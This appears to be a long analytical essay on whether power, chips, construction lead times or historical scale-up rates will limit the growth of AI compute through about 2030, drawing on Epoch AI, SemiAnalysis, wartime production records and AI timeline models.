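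Training runs also grew. According to EPRI, xAI used about 4 × 10²⁶ FLOP to train Grok 3, released in February 2025, which is about eight times as much as the largest runs Epoch AI knew of in August 2024. Less information is public about the largest runs of 2026, so the size of sites has to serve as a rough substitute for the size of runs.

By March 2026 chips seemed to be the tighter limit. Chiam and colleagues reported that the largest cloud companies would have spent even more if there had been enough logic and memory chips. In October, however, investors still worried that slow data center construction would hold back AI spending, so power and buildings continued to matter.

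The turn to on-site gas is weaker evidence than it appears. Few of the generators ordered for AI sites were due to be running by the end of 2026, so the grid still supplied most of the growth. Pandey and colleagues explain that large data centers opening in 2024 and 2025 had secured their power in 2022 and 2023, before the rush. Their success shows that those earlier contracts were sufficient, but developers may no longer have been able to get the same terms.

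The harder test of these forecasts comes in 2027 and 2028, when more sites will depend on power that developers secured after the rush began. Eliahou Ontiveros and colleagues expect the American grid to run out of spare capacity in 2027, after allowing for the reserves that operators keep for emergencies. PJM, the largest grid, secured a reserve of 14.4% in its auction for 2027–28 against a target of 20%, a shortfall of about 6.5 GW. The country is also due to add less than 10 GW of gas plants a year in 2026 and 2027.

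A firm that sells data on generating equipment still expects data center construction to speed up, and forecasts that on-site generation will power well over half of new American sites from 2028. It thinks the limited supply of large turbines has been far easier to get around than many people feared, because buyers turned to engines and fuel cells.

### The present disagreement

American electricity use barely grew for about two decades, a history that CSIS and Epoch AI interpret differently. CSIS argues that it left the country unprepared. The total rated capacity of American power plants rose by 172 GW between 2010 and about 2024, but much of the new capacity was wind and solar, which can't be relied on at peak demand. CSIS therefore finds that dependable capacity stagnated and may have fallen.

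Epoch AI replies that the country built little new power supply because it didn't need much more. If supply had been unable to keep up with demand, electricity prices should have risen, but they stayed roughly flat after inflation. This is a good argument about the past, but it doesn't show how quickly utilities can start building again after decades of slow growth.

CSIS and Epoch AI also disagree about spare capacity. CSIS says the country has effectively none, while Epoch AI says the grid has plenty most of the time. Both can be right, because CSIS counts power available at the peak and Epoch AI counts power available in other hours. Whether new data centers can use that spare power depends on whether they will cut their use at the peak. Epoch AI cites a study that found the grid could take 76 GW of new data centers if they gave up 0.25% of their annual electricity use, but warns that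 nobody has tried this on such a scale.

Epoch AI assumes that American AI data centers will need 100 GW by 2030, and it expects gas, solar and flexible demand together to cover this. Its gas figures are optimistic. It notes that GE Vernova and Siemens Energy plan to make more than 200 GW of turbines by 2030, but the United States provides only about 20–40% of their revenue. If American buyers got the same share of the turbines, they would receive roughly 40–80 GW, and utilities would want some of that. GE Vernova was also supposed to be making 20 GW a year by 2026, but it shipped only 3 GW in the second quarter.

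Cost is a better argument for Epoch AI's side. Chips cost about ten times as much as power in a leading data center, so a developer can afford much more expensive electricity. On the Dwarkesh Podcast, Patel gave the example of an H100 that costs $1.40 an hour to run and would cost about $1.50 if the price of power doubled.

Patel thinks chips will be the main limit through 2030 because their supply chain is harder to expand. A chip factory takes two to three years to build, while the fastest data centers take less than one. AI companies have already taken much of the capacity that once served phones and PCs. He expects memory and logic factories to be the limit at first, followed in 2028 or 2029 by ASML's EUV machines.

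Patel calculates that making the chips for 1 GW of Nvidia's Rubin systems requires about 2 million wafer passes through EUV machines. One machine handles about 75 wafers an hour and runs 90% of the time, so it completes about 590,000 passes a year. A gigawatt therefore needs about three and a half machines working for a year. He expects about 700 machines to be in use by 2030, enough for 200 GW of AI chips a year if they made nothing else.

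But 200 GW a year is a very high ceiling, and power could easily become the limit before the industry reaches it. Patel's own firm forecasts 84 GW of new American data centers in 2030, roughly five times what the country probably added in 2026. For chips to remain the tighter limit, the power supply would have to expand nearly as fast. Patel thinks it can, because many companies make engines, fuel cells and batteries, though he calls the shortage of construction workers a "humongous constraint".

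For now, the evidence favors Patel's view that chips are the tighter limit for the industry as a whole. CSIS's view still fits many individual sites, and it may fit the industry again if chip production grows faster than developers can connect power.

### Why a correct warning can look wrong

A forecast of a shortage describes what will happen if people don't respond to it. Suppose data centers will need 20 GW of new power in a given year, the grid can supply only 12 GW, and a forecaster warns of an 8 GW shortage. If developers respond by ordering 7 GW of generators, only 1 GW of data centers is delayed. The forecast then looks badly wrong, even though the shortage might have been 8 GW without it.

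Musk predicted that there wouldn't be enough electricity in 2025, and his own company, xAI, got around the problem that year by running rented turbines at Colossus 2. The site's growth counts against his prediction, but xAI would probably have built it much more slowly if it had waited for grid power.

This reasoning can also excuse a bad forecast, since anyone can say afterward that a warning prevented the disaster. One check is whether buyers paid to avoid the shortage. In this case they paid large deposits, as well as premiums for turbines that could arrive sooner. They would have had little reason to do so if the grid could have served them on time. This doesn't prove that the published forecasts prompted the spending, because developers were also hearing about delays directly from their utilities.

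A shortage of chips can also hide a shortage of power. If developers have power for 15 GW of new data centers but can buy chips for only 12 GW, chips are the limit and power looks plentiful. If chip supply then rises to enough for 20 GW, developers will be 5 GW short of power, even though the amount of power available has not changed.

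## How fast other industries have scaled up

Forecasts based on the details of AI's supply chain have often been wrong, in both directions. Another approach is to look at how fast other industries grew when demand jumped. The fastest civilian industries raised their output about 1.5-fold a year for several years, and American aircraft factories in the Second World War at least doubled theirs.

### How reference-class forecasting works

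People usually forecast a project from its own plan, adding up the steps and allowing a little for problems. The psychologists Daniel Kahneman and Amos Tversky called this the inside view and argued in 1979 that it makes people too optimistic. Reference-class forecasting takes an outside view instead. The forecaster chooses a group of similar past projects, measures how they turned out and uses the range of results as a first estimate. *Reference class forecasting* (Cantarelli, Davis and colleagues, 2025), a review of 61 studies, reports that dams have taken 45% longer than planned on average. At that average, a dam planned to take six years would take almost nine.

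*From Nobel Prize to project management* (Flyvbjerg, 2006) describes the method's first use in project management, on a tram line in Edinburgh. Britain has since required the method for estimating the cost of new government-backed transport projects. Critics say that complexity and ordinary error explain overruns better than optimism does. This dispute matters less for forecasting, because the record of past overruns is useful whatever caused them.

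The harder problem is choosing the group of past projects. A broad group, such as all road projects, has many cases but they differ a lot, while a narrow group has closer matches but may be too small to trust. One study in the review found that the method outperformed other methods only when the past projects were similar enough to the new one.

The result is best used as a prior, an estimate that the forecaster then adjusts using evidence about the specific case. Suppose history suggests 1.5-fold growth for an industry next year, while its suppliers' plans suggest 1.9-fold. If the plans are typically half as far off as the historical estimate, standard statistics gives them four times the weight, and the combined estimate is 1.5^0.2 × 1.9^0.8, or about 1.8-fold.

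### Epoch AI's robot forecast

*How Fast Could Robot Production Scale Up?* (Denain and Rivière, 2026), written for Epoch AI, uses this approach to examine how quickly factories could respond if robots suddenly became able to do most manual work. Its reference class is six cases in which war sharply raised demand for a manufactured product. The last column divides the growth factor after the shock by the growth factor before it.

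| Case | Yearly growth before | Yearly growth after | Acceleration |
|---|---|---|---|
| US fighter planes, Second World War | 1.25× | 2.8× | 2.2 |
| US tanks, Second World War | 2.57× | 4.47× | 1.7 |
| Soviet tanks, Second World War | 1.32× | 1.91× | 1.4 |
| US synthetic rubber, Second World War | about 1.0× | 4.65× | 4.7 |
| Small piloted drones, war in Ukraine | 1.11× | 1.32× | 1.2 |
| US and EU artillery shells, war in Ukraine | about 1.0× | 1.7× | 1.7 |

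Denain and Rivière use a range of 1.4 to 2.2, based on the cases they consider most comparable. Those cases don't seem to include rubber or drones. Leaving out rubber is reasonable because it started from almost nothing. It is harder to justify excluding drones, since they are one of the kinds of robot in the forecast.

They then assume the shock comes at the end of 2027, when factories are making 200,000 humanoid robots a year and output is doubling every nine months, or growing 2.5-fold a year. Multiplying 2.5 by 1.4 and 2.2 gives growth of 3.5- to 5.5-fold a year. After three years, output would be about 9 to 34 million robots a year, which they round to 10–30 million.

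Denain and Rivière then checked their estimate from the historical cases against what factories and suppliers could do. New factories take at least 6–9 months to build in China, and two years or more in most Western countries. Humanoids also need precise gears called reducers, and the world makes enough for only about 500,000 humanoids a year. After this check, they thought 1.5–3 million humanoids a year was clearly achievable by the end of 2030 and 5–10 million was plausible. The historical cases alone had suggested a figure two to three times higher.

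The same multipliers wouldn't work for AI today. Demand for AI chips jumped in 2023, so their current growth already includes the effect of that jump, and multiplying the growth by 1.4 or 2.2 would count the effect twice. It makes more sense to compare AI's growth directly with the growth other industries reached after demand rose.

### The record of past expansions

The aircraft figures below come from *Aircraft and Equipment*, a set of official wartime statistics, and *The Production Record*, a chapter of the US Army Air Forces' history. The counts of Liberty ships, standard cargo ships that American yards built during the war, are from mathscinotes' *Liberty Ship Production Data* (2018). The other rows are rounded public statistics for periods of rapid growth.

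| Yearly output | Start | End | Years | Growth per year |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| US military aircraft, by number | 6,028 (1940) | 95,272 (1944) | 4 | 2.0× |
| US military aircraft, by weight | 24.6 million lb (1940) | 1,101 million lb (1944) | 4 | 2.6× |
| Liberty ships | 542 (1942) | 1,294 (1943) | 1 | 2.4× |
| US gas-fired plants added | about 25 GW (2000) | nearly 60 GW (2002) | 2 | 1.5× |
| Solar panels installed worldwide | about 0.3 GW (2000) | about 17 GW (2010) | 10 | 1.5× |
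| Smartphones sold worldwide | about 170 million (2009) | about 970 million (2013) | 4 | 1.5× |
| Electric cars sold worldwide, including plug-in hybrids | about 3 million (2020) | about 17 million (2024) | 4 | 1.5× |

The similarity between the four civilian growth rates depends on the start and end dates chosen. For example, solar installations grew only about 1.2-fold a year in the following decade, to roughly 140 GW in 2020, and electric car sales more than doubled in 2021 and then grew more slowly.

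The starting year matters even more for the wartime cases. Smithsonian magazine's *300,000 Airplanes* counts 921 American warplanes in 1939 and 96,318 in 1944, or 2.5-fold growth a year by number instead of 2.0-fold. Yards completed only two Liberty ships in 1941, so starting there would give a meaningless 25-fold a year.

Growth also slowed as output rose. Aircraft production grew 3.2-fold in 1941, 2.5-fold in 1942, 1.8-fold in 1943 and 1.1-fold in 1944. The last figure partly reflects falling demand, since by the spring of 1944 factories were making more planes than the military could use.

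Output of a single product can grow faster than its industry's total output. Liberty ship output rose 2.4-fold in 1943, while total American shipping output rose 1.8-fold, from 11 to 20 million tons, according to the radio series The Engines of Our Ingenuity. AI chip production has similarly grown faster than chip production as a whole, partly by using wafers and memory that would otherwise have gone into phones and PCs.

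The Manhattan Project, which built the first atomic bombs, and the Apollo moon program are often compared with AI. They made too few units to show how fast an industry can scale, so they are more useful for comparing spending. Each cost about 0.4% of US GDP in its peak year. AI investment had reached 1.4% by early 2026, so the AI industry clearly has enough money for a project of that kind. This is still far below wartime levels. In 1944, the United States made $16.7 billion of military aircraft and related equipment, or about 7.5% of GDP.

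### Comparing like with like

AI's growth looks faster in H100-equivalents than in physical output because newer chips are more powerful. According to Epoch AI, Broadcom shipped about 800,000 of Google's TPUs in the third quarter of 2026, 65% more than in the previous quarter, while the total computing power shipped doubled. The average chip shipped was therefore about 21% more powerful than in the previous quarter.

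The wartime statistics have the same problem. American factories made about 16 times as many military aircraft engines in 1944 as in 1940, but the engines' total horsepower rose 27-fold. The number of engines is the better measure of how fast factories can expand, though horsepower might matter more to a general.

For AI, the closest equivalents to counting engines are counting packaged wafers and gigawatts. TSMC's CoWoS packaging capacity has grown about 1.9-fold a year since the end of 2024, while the computing power of AI chips sold has grown about 2.5-fold. The remaining factor of about 1.3 a year comes mostly from chips that deliver more computing power per wafer. The United States probably added 13–18 GW of data centers in 2026, 1.5 to 2.1 times the 8.5 GW it added in 2025. By both measures, AI is already expanding faster than most of the civilian cases and nearly as fast as wartime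 aircraft production, measured by number of aircraft.

During the gas plant boom, American developers added nearly 60 GW of capacity in 2002, more than three times the data center capacity probably added in the US in 2026. SemiAnalysis forecasts 84 GW of new American data centers in 2030. Reaching that would require annual additions to grow 1.5- to 1.6-fold each year for four more years. This is ambitious, but solar panels, smartphones and electric cars all grew about that fast for at least as long. The gas boom collapsed soon after its peak, which is one reason turbine makers now expand cautiously.

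### What made the fast cases fast

The wartime industries started with a lot of manufacturing capacity they could convert. Car companies made more than half of the American aircraft engines built during the war. Conversion could still be slow. Ford set up a full assembly line for B-24 bombers at Willow Run, but it started production later than most aircraft makers because car-making methods were hard to adapt. AI companies have converted warehouses, Bitcoin mines and a display factory, and TSMC is converting older chipmaking tools. But nobody can turn a car plant into a chip fab, so the AI industry has much less capacity to convert.

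Guaranteed purchases probably mattered even more. The US government paid aircraft makers their costs plus a fixed fee, and by the end of the war it owned about 90% of the country's aircraft manufacturing capacity. If orders stopped, the companies wouldn't have to pay for most of the empty factories. AI suppliers get weaker protection from their customers' deposits and multiyear contracts. But a new fab can run for decades, and its owner bears the risk after those contracts end.

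Standard designs helped shipbuilders most. *How Much Did the Liberty Shipbuilders Learn?* (Thompson, 1999) describes 16 yards building one design, with large sections assembled away from the slipway, the berth where workers join the hull before launch. Slipways were usually the bottleneck. According to the naval history blog Naval Gazing (2021), officials planned after Pearl Harbor to cut construction time from 250 days to 105 because building more yards was probably impractical. The blog also reports that the average time on the slipway fell by 80% between a yard's first round of ships and its tenth. A yard could then launch five times as many ships from the same berths.

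AI builders have standardized some buildings and electrical modules, but their chips change too often for them to standardize everything. Aircraft makers had a similar problem because combat kept revealing flaws in their designs. They mass-produced a basic model and sent finished planes to separate modification centers, which employed more than 45,000 people at their peak. Adapting a finished data center to a new chip's cooling and power needs is harder, as the redesign at Core Scientific's Denton site showed.

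Arms factories could also add night shifts. This would help AI construction sites, some of which already work around the clock, but not chip fabs, which normally run day and night. To produce more, fabs need better yields, faster machines or new buildings.

Congress also suspended a limit on aircraft makers' profits and the audits that enforced it, and officials stopped production of civilian cars to free factories and materials for the war. Some AI developers have had permit exemptions, but courts and local moratoriums can undo or block them. No government has ordered phone makers to give up their memory chips, though high prices have had some of the same effect much more gradually.

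Even with these advantages, aircraft companies ran short of managers. The five leading airframe makers averaged 3,500 employees each at the end of 1938 and over 100,000 five years later. According to a study cited in *The Production Record*, the time needed to build up management was one of the main limits on the expansion. The companies could at least train unskilled workers to do narrow tasks on an assembly line, but electricians at a data center need licenses, and engineers at a fab need years of experience.

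### Is AI a fair comparison?

These cases are famous because they succeeded, so they overstate what a typical industry can do. A less selective record comes from Greene, Gidden and colleagues (2026), in *Drivers of technology diffusion speed in countries*. They fitted S-shaped growth curves to 1,750 national records covering 112 technologies. The median technology took 27.5 years to go from 10% to 90% of its final level. On such a curve, the fastest percentage growth comes at the start:

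early growth per year = e^(4.39 ÷ years from 10% to 90%)

For the median, that is only 1.17-fold a year. Newer technologies spread faster. For those first sold around 2011, the typical time was 7.2 years, which gives early growth of about 1.8-fold a year. This record overrepresents successes, because few people keep statistics on technologies that never caught on.

Failures to scale up quickly are less well known but easy to find. Developers had announced that 7.1 GW of new electrolysers, which use electricity to make hydrogen, would start up in 2023, but only about 0.9 GW was running that year. This was largely because of weak demand, a problem AI doesn't have at present. Carbon Brief's *Can green hydrogen grow fast enough for 1.5C?* reports that hydrogen plans required installed capacity to double every year, which no energy technology has ever done.

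Greene and colleagues also found that small, simple, standardized technologies spread faster than large, complex or customized ones. AI doesn't fit neatly into either group. Chips are small and identical but extremely complex, while data centers are large and partly custom-built. These traits are also weak predictors, since no combination they tested explained more than 32% of the differences in speed.

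The small starting base is less of a problem for AI than it first appears. CoWoS capacity has already grown ninefold in three years, about as much as aircraft output had grown by 1942. Aircraft output then grew 1.8-fold in 1943, and TSMC's reported plans for 2027 imply similar growth, of roughly 1.5- to 2-fold. But one match is weak evidence, and each further doubling of packaging capacity will need twice as many new machines as the last.

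The small number of suppliers is the best reason to expect AI to scale up more slowly than the historical cases. By one estimate, there were more than 162,000 American aircraft subcontractors, so a company that couldn't get a part from one firm could often try another. For AI, one company makes all the EUV lithography machines and three make nearly all the high-bandwidth memory. Denain and Rivière note that even reducers, the scarcest robot part, don't need clean rooms or the nanometer precision of chips. Reducer production is therefore much easier to expand than chip production.

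The chip industry itself, a narrower reference class, has grown much more slowly. TSMC's total capacity has historically grown by less than 10% a year, and SK hynix expects the memory market to grow by about 25% in 2027. The supply of wafers and memory for AI can grow faster than this only while manufacturers can still divert output from other products. Packaging capacity is easier to expand, so its growth isn't a good guide to how fast wafer or memory production can grow.

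### The range that history supports

The next table applies past growth rates to AI for three years. The last column assumes that computing power per packaged wafer keeps rising 1.3-fold a year.

| Historical pace | Physical output per year | Physical output after three years | Computing power after three years |
|---|---|---|---|
| Solar in the 2010s | 1.2× | 1.7× | 3.8× |
| Fast civilian cases | 1.5× | 3.4× | 7.4× |
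| Wartime aircraft, by number | 2.0× | 8× | 18× |
| Wartime aircraft, by weight | 2.6× | 18× | 39× |

The highest and lowest results differ by a factor of ten, so history alone is little help in predicting where AI will be in 2029. Growth of 2.6-fold a year, the wartime rate measured by weight, is probably out of reach without government mobilization, and 1.2-fold seems too slow while buyers are paying deposits years ahead. A reasonable prior is that packaged wafers and new gigawatts will grow 1.3- to 2-fold a year. The upper half of that range is more likely in 2027 because much of that year's expansion is already under way. Growth in later years depends more on wafers and memory, for which the chip industry's slower past growth is a better guide.

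Under that prior, yearly output of computing power could still grow from about 5-fold to 18-fold over three years. If the recent 2.5-fold annual growth continued, output would grow almost 16-fold, near the top of the range.

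## Models of how longer lead times slow the growth of compute

Historical growth rates leave a wide range of outcomes open for AI. In September 2025, Yafah Edelman and Anson Ho of Epoch AI instead worked out how lengthening lead times would affect growth. They argued that growth will slow as AI developers get bigger, because larger amounts of computing power take longer to build.

### The argument

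Edelman and Ho start from the fact that nobody knows what a thousandfold increase in compute would earn. Such an increase would probably multiply the cost by at least a thousand. The hardware for the second phase of xAI's Colossus cost nearly $10 billion, and a thousand times that is about $10 trillion. When Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, tried to raise $7 trillion for AI infrastructure in early 2024, investors and chipmakers reacted with disbelief.

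They therefore expect investors to fund growth in steps of perhaps tenfold. After each step, the developer releases its new models, and investors look at how much the models earn before funding the next step.

Each larger step in compute also requires a kind of construction that takes longer. Edelman and Ho measure lead time from planning a project to releasing the resulting model.

| Slowest part of the project | Developer's investment in compute | Lead time |
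|---|---|---|
| Renting GPUs | under $30 million | about zero |
| Buying GPUs | $30 million to $1 billion | about 6 months |
| Building a data center | $3 billion | 1–2 years |
| Building a very large data center or power plant | $10–30 billion | 2–3 years |
| Upgrading a chip fab | $30 billion | about 2 years |
| Building a new leading-edge fab | $300 billion | 4–5 years |

Google Cloud lets customers reserve chips as little as six hours to three days ahead, so the first row is close to zero. The half year for buying GPUs fits the six months Meta took to add 10,000 A100s to a research cluster. The two years for a fab upgrade include 12–18 months for the machines to arrive. The estimate for a new fab adds time for permits and other preparation to about two and a half to three years of construction.

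Edelman and Ho conclude from this table that each tenfold increase in scale adds about a year to the lead time. This is a rough average that depends heavily on the last row. If we use the midpoints, the lead time rises by only half a year between a $3 billion data center and a $30 billion fab upgrade, then by two and a half years between the upgrade and a new fab.

### What an extra year does to growth

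Edelman and Ho thought OpenAI had a little over $15 billion worth of compute in 2025, growing 2.2-fold a year. At that pace, a tenfold increase takes about 2.9 years. If it took a year longer, growth would fall to about 1.8-fold a year.

Going from $15 billion to $1 trillion is a 67-fold increase, or 1.82 orders of magnitude. This would take 5.3 years on the old trend and 7.2 years with the delay, which moves the $1 trillion mark from around the start of 2031 to late 2032.

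But Edelman and Ho give a date of around 2035. They say that the delays accumulate but don't give a formula. One way to get their date is to assume that OpenAI's compute grows 2.2-fold in each round, and that each round starts only when the last one is finished. The first round takes a year. Each later round takes a year plus the extra lead time for the scale OpenAI has reached, so the next four take 1.3, 1.7, 2.0 and 2.4 years. OpenAI would then have $773 billion of compute, and the remaining growth would take another 0.9 years. The total is 9.3 years, which ends at the start of 2035.

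In the simple calculation, growth drops once, to 1.8-fold a year, and stays there. But when every round has to wait for the one before, growth keeps falling and is below 1.4-fold a year by the end.

The size of the added delay is also unclear. Edelman and Ho's main estimate is that lead times rise by a year per tenfold increase, but they also call a rise of "4 months instead of 8 months" plausible. The next table applies all three values.

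| Added lead time per tenfold increase | Years to $1 trillion if orders overlap | Years to $1 trillion if each round waits |
|---|---|---|
| None | 5.3 | 5.3 |
| 4 months | 5.9 | 6.7 |
| 8 months | 6.5 | 8.0 |
| 12 months | 7.2 | 9.3 |

With a 12-month delay, overlapping the orders saves more than two years. Cutting the delay from 12 months to 8 saves 0.6 years if orders overlap and 1.3 if they don't.

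### Do developers really wait?

In practice, orders overlap a great deal. Microsoft leases buildings years before it can use them, and Nvidia has committed to buy supplies into 2030. OpenAI had 1.9 GW of data center capacity at the end of 2025 and forecast a "low double-digit" number of gigawatts for 2027, according to Epoch AI. It couldn't reach that if it waited to see how each site performed before ordering the next. So the 2035 date looks too late, even if each tenfold increase does add a year.

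Investors have also been willing to commit money before seeing returns, as the lenders behind Anthropic's data centers did in early 2026. Returns have also become less uncertain as revenue has grown. OpenAI's annualized revenue rose from $13 billion in August 2025 to over $40 billion a year later, while Anthropic's reportedly rose from $9 billion at the end of 2025 to $65 billion by the end of July 2026, according to Epoch AI. Still, Anthropic's lenders wanted guarantees for most of the money, so they were more like Edelman and Ho's cautious investors than like investors who commit everything at once.

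A large campus can also be useful before it is finished. Abilene's first buildings were running more than a year before the site was due to reach 1 GW. Edelman and Ho allow for this by choosing low lead-time estimates for very large sites. Their example of a slow project was Meta's Hyperion, which they expected in late 2029 or 2030, but Epoch AI has since projected a very large cluster there by around the start of 2028. Edelman and Ho also note that a developer might use its first buildings to find problems before starting the rest, which would restore some of the delay.

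Companies can also spend more to build faster, as xAI did at Colossus 1. Edelman and Ho accept that a government program on the scale of the Manhattan Project could speed up construction even more, and that developers can start on permits before they have funding. They doubt that any of this will shorten lead times enough to prevent a slowdown.

I think the long lead times are better supported for fabs than for data centers, because no company has shown that it can build a leading-edge fab in a few months. But the table ties a new fab to a single developer's $300 billion investment, while TSMC builds fabs for all its customers together. Total AI capex is approaching $1 trillion a year, and TSMC already has four new 3-nanometer fabs on the way. When a developer reaches $300 billion, the fab it needs may already be open, though other customers may have reserved its output.

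### The forecast against the data so far

Developers' spending on compute has grown faster than both the article's starting trend and its slower forecast. In November 2026, Epoch AI estimated that this spending was growing about fourfold a year at Anthropic and threefold at OpenAI. Anthropic spent nearly $10 billion on compute and infrastructure in the third quarter of 2026, compared with $433 million in all of 2023.

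OpenAI is the better test, because Edelman and Ho used it as their example. They put its compute spending at about $13 billion a year in mid-2025. 2.2-fold growth would have brought that to $29 billion by mid-2026, but OpenAI committed to about $50 billion for the year, according to Epoch AI.

The industry as a whole has grown more slowly. Growth in sales of AI computing power fell from roughly 6-fold in 2023, when companies rushed to buy Nvidia's new H100, to about 2.5-fold a year since 2024. Epoch AI sees some signs that growth has slowed further since 2024, but they aren't statistically significant and may only reflect a lull between chip generations, as Nvidia had recorded no sales of its Rubin systems by July 2026.

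The total stock of AI computing power has grown 3.3-fold a year since 2022, according to Epoch AI. It tripled in 2025 and then grew 2.6-fold in the year to late 2026. Growth would have slowed even without longer lead times, because the surge of 2023 added a lot to a small stock. If sales keep growing 2.5-fold a year, growth in the stock will settle at 2.5-fold too.

None of this refutes Edelman and Ho, partly because it is too early. By their table, a $10–30 billion project planned when they published would produce a model between late 2027 and late 2028. The capacity that opened in 2026 was planned earlier, when projects were smaller. OpenAI and Anthropic have also been growing by taking a larger share of the world's chips, which requires no new construction and can't go on for many more years.

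Nobody can observe how fast compute would have grown with steady lead times. Chip sales would grow 2.5-fold a year if orders grew at that rate and the lag stayed the same. They would also grow 2.5-fold a year if orders grew about 4.6-fold and each tenfold increase added a year to the lag. Distinguishing the two cases requires data on orders. Microsoft's future leases more than tripled in a year, and SK hynix is sold out much further ahead than it used to be. Both suggest that the lag is getting longer. But the cause seems to be an industry-wide queue for scarce parts, whereas Edelman and Ho's explanation was about the size of each developer's next project.

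Chip sales also don't capture any increase in the wait for buildings and power, because that wait can continue after the chips are sold. The sales figures measure computing power, whereas Edelman and Ho's 2.2-fold growth is in dollars. If a dollar buys 1.35 times as much computing power each year, 2.5-fold growth in computing power equals about 1.9-fold growth in dollars. That is close to Edelman and Ho's slower forecast, although rising memory prices make the conversion unreliable for 2026.

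### From late compute to late capability

Suppose a developer's training compute would grow *g*-fold a year, but its clusters all open six months late. Its largest training run on any given date is then smaller by a factor of *g*^0.5.

The right value of *g* depends on what is being measured. *Trends in AI Supercomputers* (2025) reports that the performance of the leading machines doubled every nine months, which is growth of 2.5-fold a year. *Slowdown After 2028* compares the cluster of about 24,000 A100s that trained GPT-4 in 2022 with the chips planned for Abilene in 2026 and gets 3.55-fold a year. According to Epoch AI, the compute used in the largest language-model training runs has grown faster, about 5-fold a year since 2020, partly because the runs have become longer.

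| Yearly growth in training compute | Size of the run, compared with no delay | Delay in capability if algorithms keep improving 3.5-fold a year |
|---|---|---|
| 2.5-fold | 63% | 2.5 months |
| 3.55-fold | 53% | 3.0 months |
| 4-fold | 50% | 3.2 months |
| 5-fold | 45% | 3.4 months |

The last column is shorter than six months because better algorithms let developers get more from the same chips. Forecasters multiply training compute by this gain in efficiency to get "effective compute". If compute grows 5-fold a year and algorithms improve 3.5-fold, effective compute grows 17.5-fold. A developer whose run is 2.24 times too small is then 3.4 months behind. In general:

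delay in capability = delay in compute × ln *g* ÷ (ln *g* + ln *a*)

where *a* is the yearly improvement in algorithms. The value of 3.5 comes from Whitfill, Snodin and Becker (2025), in *Forecasting AI Time Horizon Under Compute Slowdowns*.

This calculation assumes that researchers find better algorithms just as quickly when their chips arrive late. That is doubtful, because they test new ideas by training models. Whitfill and colleagues make the opposite assumption, that compute for experiments is the only input that limits algorithmic progress:

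d*A*/d*t* ∝ *A*^(1−*β*) × *E*^*λ*

Here *A* is the efficiency of the algorithms and *E* is the compute available for experiments. The exponent *λ* sets how much extra compute helps, and a positive *β* means ideas get harder to find. If all of a developer's compute arrives six months late, its algorithms also fall six months behind. The true algorithmic delay is probably between three and six months.

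A lasting slowdown in compute growth sets back AI capability more than a single delay does. Whitfill and colleagues measure capability by time horizon, the length of task, in human working time, that an AI agent can complete at a given success rate. At a 50% success rate, the horizon doubled about every seven months from 2019 to 2025. In their model, the horizon's growth rate is proportional to that of compute, so halving the growth rate of compute also halves the growth rate of the horizon.

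Using OpenAI's own spending forecasts, in which compute growth slows from about 2028, the model predicts that AI able to complete month-long tasks half the time will arrive in 2033 instead of 2029. For an 80% success rate, the delay is seven years, because that milestone comes later and more of the progress toward it happens at the slower rate.

The evidence for this model is limited. It implies that time horizon should rise with training compute at the same rate in any family of AI models that share the same algorithms. Whitfill and colleagues tested this on Meta's Llama 3.1 and Alibaba's Qwen 2.5. A single slope explained about 91% of the variation within each family and benchmark, but the gains leveled off somewhat for the largest models. The model also fits the recent trend poorly. AI Futures Project's *AI Futures Model* (2025) estimates that time horizon has doubled about every four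 months since 2024, but compute growth didn't speed up to match. AI Futures Project suspects a one-time boost from scaling up reinforcement learning, in which a model learns from trial and error.

### How AI timeline models treat supply limits

Forecasts of when AI will reach a given level of ability depend on an assumption about future compute, which published models handle quite differently.

*GATE* (2025), Epoch AI's model of AI and the economy, links investment to effective compute. It doesn't explicitly include the delays that Edelman and Ho describe, and it implies that investing $25 trillion in AI now would be optimal. Edelman and Ho call that result dubious, and it shows how inaccurate a model can be if it converts money into compute too easily.

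AI 2027's *Compute Forecast* starts from the supply chain instead. It projected that the world's AI compute would grow 2.25-fold a year, from 10 million H100-equivalents in March 2025 to 100 million in December 2027, which implies about 41 million at the end of 2026. Epoch AI estimates that 20 million had been sold by the end of 2025. Growth of 2.6-fold in 2026 would bring that to about 52 million, so this supply-based forecast has so far been a little too low.

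Other models use a fixed schedule for compute. In *A simpler AI timelines model predicts 99% AI R&D automation in ~2032* (2026), from the AI evaluation group METR, compute grows 2.6-fold a year until 2029. Growth then drops to 2-fold in 2030 and falls gradually to 1.25-fold by 2058. In the median simulation, AI research and development reaches 99% automation in late 2032. Thomas Kwa, who built the model, found that this date depends mostly on how quickly software improvements get harder to find and how quickly better AI takes over more research tasks. But he gives only one path for compute, so his results don't show how much a slower path would matter.

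AI Futures Project's model also takes a projected schedule of compute as an input, and the group expects shortages of chips, energy and investment to slow compute growth. When the group lowered its projections for both compute and research staff in December 2025, its forecast date for an AI that outperforms the best human programmers became about a year later.

The largest disagreement is over how much AI can improve without more chips. Whitfill and colleagues assume that software alone cannot produce rapid progress. Forethought's *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent a Software Intelligence Explosion?* (2025) argues that there is a good chance limited compute won't slow such progress.

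The timing of that progress matters as much as its speed. *Q3.5 Timelines Update* (Lifland, Halstead and colleagues, November 2026) forecasts that AI able to replace the best human AI researchers will probably arrive in 2027, unless developers or governments deliberately slow down. Its main evidence is a METR estimate that Anthropic is making progress about twice as fast as it used to, mostly because of AI. If the forecast is right, longer lead times will have little effect on that date, because the data centers that will run in 2027 are already under construction. METR's median date of 2032 would leave time for delays in building fabs or power plants to have an effect.
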